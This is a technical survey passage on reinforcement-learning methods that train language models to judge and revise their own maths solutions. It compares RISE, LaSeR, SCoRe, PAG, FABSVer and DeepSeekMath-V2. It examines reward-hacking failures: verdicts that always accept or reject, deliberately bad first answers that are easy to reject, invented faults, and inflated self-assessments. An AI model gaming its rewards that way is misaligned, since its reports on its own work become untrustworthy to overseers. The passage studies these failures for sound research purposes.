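The average runs over problems, the answers the model samples for each problem, and the verdicts it samples for each answer. The solving reward depends on whether the answer matches the reference, and the verdict reward on whether the verdict matches the outcome label. If the model answers Tina's problem with 11 and then judges that answer "incorrect", it gets no reward for the solution and full reward for the verdict.

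An error in the answer key now distorts both rewards. The published reference answer to Tina's problem is 11, which is wrong, so a model trained on it would be rewarded both for answering 11 and for accepting 11 as correct.

Taken literally, the formula also rewards the solver for writing answers that are easy to judge, because the verdict reward depends on the answer. The methods described here avoid this by treating the solution and the verdict as separate pieces of text. Training makes a wrong verdict less likely but does not lower the reward for the solution. Solving and verifying still affect each other through the shared weights.

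This scheme has several variations. Some methods alternate between solving and verifying or have the model compare pairs of answers. Chen and colleagues also train on verdicts alone, and Pan and colleagues have the model write its solution and verdict in a single pass.

### When one verdict is usually right

Rewarding correct verdicts can favor a verifier that is useless for selecting answers. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct. A verifier that always says "correct" earns an average verdict reward of 0.8, while one that accepts 75% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones earns only 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.76. Yet keeping only the answers that the second verifier accepts would raise accuracy from 80% to 94%, while the first verifier would leave it unchanged.

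The usual remedy is to train on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. With true positive rate T and false positive rate F, the average reward becomes

½T + ½(1 − F) = ½ + ½(T − F).

The constant verdict now earns a reward of 0.5, and the useful verifier earns 0.775. The reward depends only on T − F, which must also be positive for verifier gain.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) saw this problem in *Critique to Verify*. Most of their training examples were incorrect solutions, and reinforcement learning led the verifier to answer "False" to almost everything. They balanced the training data by sampling correct and incorrect solutions equally, and used only problems that the solver got right less than 60% of the time. Their verifier was a separate model, but training a shared model on the same reward gives it the same incentive.

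Balancing a whole batch still leaves the verifier another shortcut. It can score well by recognizing easy problems, as can probes that predict correctness from hidden states, even if it can't tell a good answer from a bad one to the same problem.

*CoVerRL* (2026), a method for training without an answer key, removes this shortcut by pairing one answer treated as correct with one treated as incorrect for the same problem. If the verifier accepts the first with probability *a* and the second with probability *b*, its expected reward for the pair is *a* + (1 − *b*), or 1 + (*a* − *b*). Recognizing that the problem is easy raises *a* and *b* equally, so it doesn't increase the reward.

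Balancing also makes the verdicts stricter or more lenient than the real mix of answers would justify. Without balancing, the best policy is to accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If 80% of answers are correct, balancing raises this threshold from 50% to 80%, so the verifier would reject an answer with a 70% chance of being right. This does no harm if the scores are only used to rank answers, but it would mislead a user who reads "incorrect" as "probably wrong".

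### RISE: solving and judging in one update

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, introduced RISE, which trains both tasks by reinforcement learning. Each round has five steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems.
2. A program gives each solution a score of 1 if the final answer is correct, −0.5 if it is incorrect, and −1 if the solution doesn't present a final answer in the required format.
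3. The method selects 128 of these solutions and inserts each into a verification prompt with its problem. The prompt states the scoring rules and asks for a short analysis followed by a score.
4. The model writes eight assessments of each selected solution. The program compares the score in each assessment with the one it gave in step 2 and rewards the assessment on the same scale.
5. The solutions and assessments go into one batch, and PPO updates the model on all of them together.

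The solutions are on-policy, so the model always practices on the kinds of errors it currently makes. The published procedure has no step for balancing correct and incorrect solutions.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models of three sizes on 8,523 of the harder MATH problems, and trained comparison models the same way but without the verification task. The table gives percentages averaged over five sets of mathematics problems. The last column shows the approximate accuracy a verifier would get by rejecting every answer from the RISE model. This is an upper limit because solutions without a properly presented answer receive a separate score.

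| Model size (parameters) | Solving, without verdict training | Solving, RISE | Verifying, without verdict training | Verifying, RISE | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 7 billion | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 | 57.1 |

Much of the improvement in verifying could come from a change in the default verdict, from accepting answers to rejecting them. A verifier that accepts every answer is right as often as the solver is, and the comparison models' verdicts were only slightly more accurate than that. After RISE, the smallest model's verdicts were no more accurate on average than rejecting every answer. On AIME 2024, it solved 2.9% of problems and correctly judged 85.0% of its answers, but rejecting them all would have been right about 97% of the time.

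The results on MATH-500 are much better evidence of a real skill. The smallest model solved 54.6% of those problems, so giving the same verdict every time would have been right at most 54.6% of the time, but 75.9% of its verdicts were correct. The largest model's verdicts were correct 83.8% of the time, 9 points more than it could have achieved by always giving the same verdict.

Voting is another test of the verdicts, because giving every answer the same verdict would not change the result. With four answers per problem, weighting the votes by the model's own verdicts added 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model but only 0.2 for the 3-billion-parameter one.

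Liu and colleagues also tried taking the solutions for the verification prompts from a comparison model that had finished training. Solving accuracy stayed about the same, but verifying accuracy dropped substantially. This agrees with *Generate & Rank*'s finding that a model should train on its own errors. But a finished model also solves more problems correctly than a model early in training, so the mix of correct and incorrect examples probably differed too.

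The training may also have affected checks inside the solutions. Words such as "verify" and "recheck" appeared in 6.5% of the largest RISE model's solutions and 5.5% of its comparison model's. Among solutions containing such words, accuracy was 33.2% for the RISE model and 26.7% for the comparison model. About nine-tenths of that difference in accuracy comes from one set of 40 problems, where the percentages correspond to 10 correct solutions out of 26 for the RISE model and 2 out of 23 for the comparison model.

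### RL^V: learning verdicts from answers already written

RISE has to generate extra text for its verdicts. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, avoid this with a method called RL^V. The solver learns by reinforcement learning as usual. The verifier learns by next-token prediction from the same solutions, with "Yes" as the correct next token after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one. The objective is

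objective = reinforcement learning objective + λ × average log-probability of the right verdict.

The method repeats examples from the rarer class until the two are equally common, so it can use every solution produced in training.

Next-token prediction also lets the model learn from a wrong answer that it accepts every time. GRPO can't do this because every verdict gets the same reward. If the model gives "No" a probability of 1% after a wrong answer, the loss is large and training pushes that probability up. The drawback is that the model learns to give a verdict without any written reasoning.

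At test time, the model samples many solutions, scores each by the probability of "Yes", adds up the scores of solutions that share a final answer, and picks the answer with the highest total. Sareen and colleagues compared this with an ordinarily trained model that was asked the same question about its solutions but had not been trained to answer it. Most of their experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on MATH.

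With 512 solutions per problem, RL^V's accuracy on MATH-500 was 4% higher than the ordinary model's, and it needed as little as 1/32 of the samples to match that model's accuracy. On the physics questions in GPQA, a subject outside its training, its accuracy was more than 10% higher. It also did better on MATH², a set of harder problems that each combine two skills. With a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces, RL^V achieved 1.2 to 1.6 times the baseline's success rate on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

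These comparisons involve two differently trained solvers, so some of the gain could come from better solutions. In a separate test, the RL^V verifier scored solutions from the original Qwen model, which solved only 34.1% of problems on the first attempt. Weighting that model's votes by the verifier's scores gave 5% higher accuracy than unweighted majority voting. What the verifier had learned about correctness therefore also applied to another model's answers.

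Sharing the weights seems to have barely reduced the verifier's accuracy, which was comparable to that of a separate verifier trained on solutions from the same run. Attaching a classifier to the shared network, as Shen and colleagues had done, worked worse for both solving and verifying.

### What the weight does

Sareen and colleagues also varied λ and measured the accuracy of verdicts on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, where always giving the same verdict scores 50%. With GRPO as the reinforcement learning algorithm, raising λ increased verifying accuracy from about 50% to about 80% but lowered solving accuracy from about 54% to about 35%.

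The tradeoff was much milder with Leave-One-Out PPO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the other answers to the same problem. Verification accuracy rose over the same range before leveling off, while solving accuracy peaked near λ = 1 and then declined slightly. A weight that works with one algorithm may therefore seriously harm performance with another.

GRPO-Verif, from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Solving to Verifying*, adds rewarded verdicts to GRPO. For each problem, the model writes eight solutions and one assessment of each, ending in "PASS" or "FAIL". Solutions and assessments get 1 if correct, −1 if incorrect and −1.5 if they contain no valid answer or verdict. The method calculates advantages separately for the eight solutions and the eight assessments, and then maximizes

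solution term + α × assessment term.

Wang and colleagues say the adjustable weight α can be used to study how verdict training affects solving, but they report results only for α = 0.2. RL^V is therefore better evidence about the weight, although it trains verdicts by next-token prediction instead of rewards.

At that setting, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved an average of 38.5% of problems across four sets, compared with 38.4% after ordinary GRPO. Verification accuracy rose from 32.9% to 37.1%. Nearly all of this gain came from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 25% to 40%, a difference of six problems.

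Both verifying scores are also lower than the scores from giving every answer the same verdict. Accepting every answer from the GRPO-Verif model would have been right 38.5% of the time, and rejecting every answer 61.5%. On each of the four sets, the model's verifying accuracy was within 5 points of its solving accuracy, as it would be if the model accepted nearly everything. Wang and colleagues also report that ordinary GRPO improved verifying, from 16.2% to 32.9%. But if a model accepts all its answers, its verifying accuracy rises whenever it solves more problems, even if it gets no better at judging answers.

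### LaSeR: a verdict from one token

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, reduce the verdict to a single number read after the model finishes its answer. Their method starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let π₀(z) be the probability that the starting model gives to token z as its verdict, r(z) the reward for that verdict, and β the strength of the penalty. The best possible trained model then gives the token the probability

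π(z) = π₀(z) × exp(r(z) ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z is the normalizing term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(z) = β × log(π(z) ÷ π₀(z)) + β × log Z.

Now let z be the token that stands for "this answer is correct". The model earns a reward of 1 for writing z after a correct answer and 0 for writing it after an incorrect one, so the reward is the same as the outcome label. If log Z is close to zero, the label approximately equals β times the log-probability ratio of z, so this ratio can serve as the verdict without the model having to write one.

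Whether Z can be dropped depends on the choice of token. Only the right verdict earns a reward. If the starting model gives that verdict probability ε, then

Z = 1 + ε × (exp(1 ÷ β) − 1).

Because exp(1 ÷ β) can be very large, ε must be far smaller than exp(−1 ÷ β). Yang and colleagues use β = 0.1, so exp(1 ÷ β) is about 22,000. They chose a token that isn't needed in mathematics, such as a marker for the start of an image, which has a probability of about e⁻²³ after an answer. Z then differs from 1 by about two parts in a million.

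The word "Yes" would not work as well. Yang and colleagues put its probability after a finished answer at less than e⁻⁹. At e⁻⁹, Z would be about 3.7 and the dropped term about 0.13, on a scale where the labels are 0 and 1. For the ratio to match a label of 1, "Yes" would need a probability of 2.7, which is impossible.

The starting model's log-probability for the unused token hardly varies from one answer to another, so the method replaces it with a constant, −23 for the Qwen models. The score is then

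score = 0.1 × (log-probability of the token + 23).

If the model answers Tina's problem with 14 and the log-probability afterward is −14, the score is 0.9. If the model answers 11 and the log-probability afterward is −21, the score is 0.2. Scores above 0.5 count as acceptance.

Training adds a penalty for the squared difference between this score and the outcome label. It weights each answer in inverse proportion to the size of its class. In a batch with 80 correct and 20 incorrect answers, each correct one has a weight of 0.625 and each incorrect one 2.5, so both classes have the same total weight. The theory defines the target for the score, and the model learns to match it from labeled examples.

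Even a perfect score of 1 leaves the token with a probability of only e⁻¹³, about two in a million, so the verdict barely changes the model's normal output. When Yang and colleagues instead trained the model to give the token a probability near 1 after correct answers, it became markedly worse at solving problems. RL^V also aims for probabilities near 1, but it prompts the model with a question first, so this experiment doesn't test it directly. Problem solving also got worse in LaSeR when the penalty on the score had a larger weight.

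The table compares LaSeR with ordinary GRPO on competition mathematics. The verifying score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of correct answers accepted and the percentage of incorrect answers rejected. A verifier that always gave the same verdict would score 0, and one that accepted 80% of correct answers and rejected 80% of incorrect ones would score 80.

| Starting model | Solving, GRPO (%) | Solving, LaSeR (%) | Verifying, GRPO | Verifying, LaSeR |
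|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 42.7 | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 77.6 |

The two 7-billion-parameter models trained with LaSeR judged their own answers about as well as a separate 72-billion-parameter reward model, which scored 80.0 and 76.8 on the same answers. This is the clearest evidence among these methods that a model can learn to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones, because the measure gives no credit for judging every answer the same way. However, the measure pools answers to different problems, so part of the score could come from recognizing hard problems.

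In the later part of training, LaSeR also mixes the model's own scores into the reward for its solutions, so the gains in solving don't come from verdict training alone. Without this step, solving accuracy across the three models was 32.4%, 41.1% and 45.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B scored lower than with ordinary GRPO.

LaSeR was less successful outside mathematics. On general reasoning questions, where another language model supplied the labels, the verifying score during training reached only 65 to 70. Yang and colleagues suggest that the labels were noisy and that the model was weaker at these questions to begin with.

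### Gains and costs compared

| Method | Extra text generated in training | Source of the verdict | Change in solving | Change in verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | one assessment per eight solutions | score at the end of a written assessment | +0.4 to +1.2 points | +23 to +48 points of accuracy |
| RL^V | none | probability of "Yes" | depends on algorithm and weight | from about 50% to about 80% on balanced data |
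| GRPO-Verif | one assessment per solution | "PASS" or "FAIL" at the end of a written assessment | +0.1 points | +4.2 points of accuracy |
| LaSeR | none | log-probability of one unused token | +0.5 to +2.0 points | +22 to +39 points on the harmonic mean |

Verifying improved more than solving wherever the two can be compared. The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because RISE and GRPO-Verif measured accuracy on unbalanced mixes of correct and incorrect answers, where a change in the model's default verdict can look like a gain in skill. The studies also used different models and training problems, and none of the models had more than 7 billion parameters.

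Pan and colleagues calculate that if a model writes *k* solutions to each of N problems and *m* assessments of each solution, it generates N × k × (1 + m) texts, compared with N × k without the assessments. With one assessment per solution, as in GRPO-Verif, the number doubles. RISE assesses only a sample of its solutions, so in its standard setting the number grows by an eighth, from 8,192 to 9,216 per round.

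The methods also differ in how much computation they need when the trained model is in use. To choose among eight answers, a RISE model has to write eight assessments. An RL^V model processes each answer followed by a short question and computes the probability of one word, while a LaSeR model processes one more token per answer.

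## Training the check as a step inside the answer

RISE rewards a verdict for being right, but the verdict has no effect on the answer. Other methods put the solution, the verdict and any second attempt into one sequence, so that "incorrect" leads to another attempt and "correct" ends the process. A check can then also earn a reward by leading to a correct final answer. This raises the problem of credit assignment, which is how to divide a reward among the steps that led to it.

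### SCoRe: learning to revise

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced SCoRe, the first method to produce a clear gain from intrinsic self-correction. The model solves a problem, is told that there might be an error, and writes the solution again. It doesn't write a verdict on its first answer and judges it only by changing or keeping it.

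Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised training, in which the model imitates examples of corrections. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH-500, as percentages of all problems.

| Training | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| the model's own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
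| the same, plus correct answers left correct | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| wrong answers paired with correct ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| the same, plus correct answers left correct | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Supervised training failed in two ways. The examples contained errors the model had made before this training, and as training went on, it got better at correcting those errors but worse at correcting its new ones. The model also tended to repeat its first answer with few or no changes.

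Reinforcement learning solves the first problem, because the model practices on its current errors, but it doesn't solve the second. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded correct second answers, both answers improved but the difference between them did not grow. On the training problems, a model can get just as much reward by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it as the second answer.

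SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and strongly penalizes any drift in the first answer from the original model's behavior, so the model can earn more only by revising better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (reward of second answer − reward of first answer).

With α = 10, the value Kumar and colleagues used, the second answer's reward is 11 for correcting an error, 1 for staying correct, 0 for staying wrong and −10 for replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. If the model were trained on the sum of both answers' rewards, failing first and then succeeding would earn 11, while being right twice would earn only 2. SCoRe avoids this incentive to fail first by training each answer only on its own reward.

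After training, the model's second answers were 4.4 points more accurate than its first, whereas before training they were 11.2 points less accurate. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The gain between answers fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, accuracy rose by 12.2 points between answers, from 52.4% to 64.6%.

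### A correct rejection and a failed repair

Adding a written verdict makes credit assignment harder. Suppose a model answers Tina's problem with 11, correctly rejects it, and then answers 16, which is also wrong. The table uses GRPO's formula to compare this sequence with three others. Under final-answer reward, every token in a sequence gets the same advantage. Under separate rewards, first answers, verdicts and second answers each form their own group.

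| Sequence | Final-answer reward, all steps | Separate reward, first answer | Separate reward, verdict | Separate reward, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, "incorrect", 16 | −1 | −0.58 | +0.58 | −1 |
| 11, "incorrect", 14 | +1 | −0.58 | +0.58 | +1 |
| 14, "correct" | +1 | +1.73 | +0.58 | none |
| 11, "correct" | −1 | −0.58 | −1.73 | none |

When the reward depends only on the final answer, training discourages the correct rejection in the first row as strongly as the mistaken acceptance in the last row. In the second row, it encourages the wrong first answer because the model later fixed it. Using separate rewards fixes both problems.

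Final-answer reward can still teach the model to reject 11, because rejecting it sometimes leads to 14 and accepting it never does. But this depends on how well the model can correct the answer. If its second attempts always fail, accepting and rejecting 11 both get a reward of 0, and the model doesn't learn which verdict was right.

Another solution is to compare several second attempts at the same first answer. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart, starts this way and later trains both attempts together. For reasoning traces that aren't split into separate turns, *Know When to Stop* assigns credit to each segment based on the intermediate answer it reaches. This often raised the rate at which models corrected wrong intermediate answers on AIME.

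### SPOC: a reward for every turn

In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to alternate between proposing solutions and judging whether they are correct, without further prompting. With their method, SPOC, the model continues until it accepts one of its solutions.

Llama models don't normally write in this form, so SPOC begins with supervised training. The model samples several solutions to a problem. It is then given a correct solution for reference and another to check, and it writes a short explanation of any error, followed by a verdict. The training examples leave out the reference solution, so the trained model has to judge without one. Balancing examples of correct and incorrect solutions made the verdicts more accurate and the later reinforcement learning more stable.

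Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding the turns:

- "Corr" rewards each correct solution and each correct verdict.
- "Last" rewards correct solutions, but only if the final solution is correct, and gives verdicts nothing.
- "All" rewards solutions in the same way as "Last" and gives the accompanying verdicts the same reward, whether they are right or wrong.

They treat the solver and the verifier as two players in a game and argue that "Corr" has a unique Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In that equilibrium, both the solutions and the verdicts are correct. Under "Last" and "All", the verifier gets the same reward whatever its verdict, so correct solutions with wrong verdicts are also an equilibrium.

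The claim is true of the reward tables. Under "Corr", each player's reward depends only on its own correctness, so being correct is always best. But we can infer little about training from this, because a model can't simply choose to be correct, and the tables leave out how a verdict affects whether the model gets another attempt.

The choice of reward made little difference. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 61.0% of MATH-500 with "Corr", 59.8% with "Last" and 58.4% with "All". On two smaller sets, "Last" and "All" each beat "Corr" once, by a single problem.

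The next table shows MATH-500 results for "Corr", in percentages. For comparison, the third column gives results for the same reinforcement learning algorithm without solution-and-verdict turns.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | SPOC, first answer | SPOC, second answer | Wrong first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.2 | 55.2 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.8 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 77.4 | 87 |
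| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.6 | 76.6 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 78 |

Most of the improvement was in the first answer. For Llama-3.1-70B, the second attempt contributed only 0.4 points of the 11.6-point improvement. Zhao and colleagues say this is expected at the equilibrium, since a model that solves the problem immediately has nothing to correct. But Llama-3.1-70B still got 115 first answers wrong and accepted 100 of them. Its verdicts were 80% accurate, while accepting every answer would have been 77% accurate.

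SPOC's largest reported gain is mostly an artifact of the prompt format. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, SPOC raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces from 62.6% to 87.2%. But the same model scores 88.9% without SPOC training when prompted in the format it was built for.

### PAG: revising only after a rejection

*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses neither SCoRe's first stage nor SPOC's supervised training. The model solves a problem and then receives an instruction to check the solution step by step and end with "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong". It writes a second solution only if it says the answer is wrong. Each solution and each verdict earns a reward of 1 if it is correct, and second solutions also get SCoRe's bonus, with α = 1.

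When Jiang and colleagues made the model revise every answer, it soon stopped changing them, as in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. A version that checked its answers but never revised them also ended with lower accuracy. With selective revision, the model writes a second solution only after declaring the first wrong, so copying the first would make little sense.

The table shows, in percent, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500 and the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter one on four problem sets.

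| Training | 1.5 billion, first answer | 1.5 billion, final answer | 7 billion, first answer | 7 billion, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two attempts, no verdict | 62.1 | 64.0 | 35.8 | 36.9 |
| SCoRe, reimplemented | 61.9 | 63.9 | 34.8 | 37.4 |
| PAG | 62.2 | 65.2 | 36.3 | 38.3 |

PAG improved the model's judging more than its final answers. After training, the smaller model accepted 91.2% of its correct answers and 34.2% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 problems, it would reject about 25 wrong answers and 5 correct ones. Accuracy rose by only 3 points, so the model fixed at most about 8 of those 25 wrong answers, and that many only if it also made all 5 correct ones wrong.

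At these rates, PAG writes a second solution for about 30 of 100 problems, while SCoRe writes one for all 100. But PAG also writes 100 verdicts, and in the examples that Jiang and colleagues print, the checks work through most of the solution again. PAG therefore avoids most unnecessary second attempts but may not generate less text than SCoRe.

Like SCoRe, PAG trains each turn only on its own reward. When Jiang and colleagues let rewards from later turns count towards earlier ones, the model began to label every answer wrong, because that verdict triggered a second attempt whose reward could add to the verdict's own.

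A simplified calculation, without the bonus, shows the incentive. Suppose the model assigns probability *p* to its first answer being correct, and second attempts succeed 60% of the time. Accepting the answer gives an expected reward of *p*. Rejecting it gives 1 − *p* for the verdict plus 0.6 for the second attempt. Rejection therefore has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is below 0.8, whereas with separate rewards the threshold is 0.5. If second attempts succeed 90% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.95.

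Rewarding only the last turn had the opposite effect. The model accepted every answer and concentrated on getting the first one right. This policy is easier to learn than telling right answers from wrong ones, though it isn't the best possible, because rejecting a wrong answer gives the model a chance to fix it. A third variant rewarded every turn except the first answer, and the model began to write bad first answers, which are easy to reject correctly.

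### Rewards for changing an answer

Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, train the skills in separate stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage rewards the initial answer and the verdict, and excludes the text of any revision from the update. The second trains the whole sequence, with a large reward for a successful repair, a mild penalty for a failed one, and heavier penalties for revising an answer that was already correct, especially if the revision makes it wrong.

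This scheme penalizes the correct rejection in Tina's problem. The revision reward is 0 if the model accepts 11, but if it rejects 11 and then answers 16, it gets the mild penalty, which the second stage also applies to the verdict. A model that seldom repairs its errors could therefore learn to stop reporting them. Across eight sets of problems, the method raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 48.0%, compared with 46.6% for ordinary GRPO. The method's supervised training used critiques and revisions written by teacher models, so not all of the gain comes from the rewards.

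In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) have the model argue against its own answer, judge whether the opposing answer is correct, and then give a final answer. They train the first answer, the verdict and the final answer on one reward, which adds 1 for a correct first answer, 0.4 for a correct verdict and 1 for a correct final answer. A correct final answer adds 2 instead if both the first answer and the opposing answer were wrong. The maximum reward is therefore 2.4 whether the first answer is right or wrong, so the model can't exceed what it could earn with a correct first answer by deliberately giving a wrong one.

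They then tested whether models kept their correct answers when other models challenged them. Models trained with SCoRe gave up correct answers about as often as the untrained models did. The new method reduced this rate by an average of 25 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 36 for Gemma-2 9B. The arguments come from another model, so the test measures resistance to bad arguments rather than intrinsic self-verification.

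### FABSVer: one pass and a moving reference

Pan and colleagues' method, FABSVer, puts the solution and verdict in one sequence but doesn't let the model try again. Because the verdicts don't require extra texts, the model generates N × k texts in total instead of N × k × (1 + m).

The whole sequence gets one reward: 1 if the solution and verdict are both correct, 0.5 if only the solution is correct, 0.25 if only the verdict is correct, and 0 otherwise. Combining the rewards brings back the credit assignment problem. In a group with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, GRPO gives the last sequence an advantage of −1.73, so training discourages a correct solution because the verdict after it was wrong. In a group with rewards of 0.25, 0, 0 and 0, training encourages a wrong solution because the verdict correctly marked it as wrong.

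The reward also favors accepting answers. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the verdict "correct" gives an average reward of *p*, while "incorrect" gives 0.5*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*). Accepting gives a higher average reward whenever *p* exceeds one third. Early in training, the models did call nearly all their answers correct, and only later learned to identify errors.

FABSVer also changes the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Pan and colleagues noticed that the reward grew slowly late in training, when the trained model had almost stopped moving away from this reference. They prove that

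average reward ≤ KL + log(average of e^reward under the reference model),

where KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. If the reference earns a reward of 1 on 10% of attempts and 0 on the rest, the second term is 0.16. With a KL of 0.3, the average reward can't exceed 0.46.

FABSVer periodically replaces the reference with the current model, which resets KL to zero. If the current model earns an average of 0.35, again in rewards of 1 and 0, the second term becomes 0.47, and the same KL of 0.3 now allows an average reward of up to 0.77. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so it can't show that the penalty slowed learning. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which resetting the reference every four passes through the data improved verifying accuracy by 1.7 to 6.2 points and solving accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points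 over a fixed reference. Pan and colleagues don't compare resetting with removing the penalty altogether, which is what PAG does.

The table compares FABSVer with RISE on the same five sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy is given as a percentage, and the last column shows the score a verifier would get by rejecting every answer from the FABSVer model.

| Model size (parameters) | GPU hours, FABSVer / RISE | Solving, FABSVer / RISE | Verifying, FABSVer / RISE | Rejecting everything |
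|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 98 / 192 | 26.6 / 24.4 | 79.8 / 74.5 | 73.4 |
| 3 billion | 136 / 192 | 33.9 / 33.5 | 77.0 / 74.3 | 66.1 |
| 7 billion | 244 / 384 | 44.1 / 42.9 | 73.7 / 69.2 | 55.9 |

FABSVer's verdicts were more accurate than rejecting every solution at every model size, whereas the smallest RISE model's were not. But the two smaller FABSVer models had an advantage, because Pan and colleagues first trained them on 5,000 correct responses from the 7-billion-parameter model's run. Without the reference resets, the two larger FABSVer models solved slightly fewer problems than the RISE models of the same size.

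FABSVer needed 29% to 49% less computing time than RISE. Writing fewer texts can't explain most of that difference, because RISE's assessments add only an eighth to the number of texts. Some of the difference may come from the training algorithm, since FABSVer uses GRPO and RISE uses PPO, which takes more compute.

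## Training the criticism as well as the verdict

Most of the methods described so far reward a verifier only for its verdict, even though a solver uses the verifier's reasons to repair its answer. If a verifier rejects 11 as the answer to Tina's problem because "three 12-packs hold 38 sodas", the verdict is right, but a solver that follows the critique will change a correct multiplication and leave the stray 3 in place.

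### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

An outcome label can't teach a verifier to locate a flaw, because the label contains no information about where the flaw is. Suppose the verifier writes two critiques of the solution that ends in 11. One identifies the stray 3 and the other miscounts the packs. Both end in "incorrect", so both match the label and GRPO gives them the same advantage.

Rewarding a verifier for correct verdicts discourages it from inventing faults in correct solutions, because an invented fault there leads to a wrong verdict. This effect is weak on hard problems, because most solutions to them are wrong.

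Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, give an example. The problem asks how many triples of whole numbers from 1 to 5 make (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) not divisible by 4. The correct answer is 48. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered 54 and then, as the verifier, rejected its answer. But in its critique it recalculated the count as 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 and concluded that the answer "is actually correct". A program that grades only the verdict would give this critique full marks.

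*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Experts annotated 888 proofs that language models had written for undergraduate and doctoral problems. Eleven models then judged the proofs, and another model compared their critiques with the experts' notes. On average, the models rejected 57% of the flawed proofs, but they rejected only 45% of the flawed proofs for reasons that matched the notes. About a fifth of the correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73% of the flawed proofs, 55% for matching reasons.

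### Grading the critique in DeepSeekMath-V2

Proofs often have no final answer for a program to compare with a reference. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how DeepSeek trained a model to write and judge proofs using scores from mathematicians instead. The team collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these proofs on a three-point scale:

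- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes a critique that lists any faults, and ends with a score. At first, its reward was

verifier reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|),

where format is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof earns 0.5.

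Shao and colleagues noticed that a verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the faults. They therefore trained a meta-verifier, a model that judges critiques. Experts scored the verifier's critiques on whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these expert scores by reinforcement learning. The verifier's reward then became

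verifier reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × quality of critique,

with the quality supplied by the meta-verifier. A right score supported only by invented faults now earns nothing if the meta-verifier recognizes them.

The extra reward raised the average quality of the critiques on held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The same meta-verifier supplied the reward and measured the quality of the critiques, so part of the rise may reflect biases in its scoring.

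### The solver's analysis of its own proof

When Shao and colleagues asked the solver to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct, even if the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They dealt with this by rewarding the self-assessment as well. The solver writes a proof Y, followed by a critique Z with a score, and its reward is

R = format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z).

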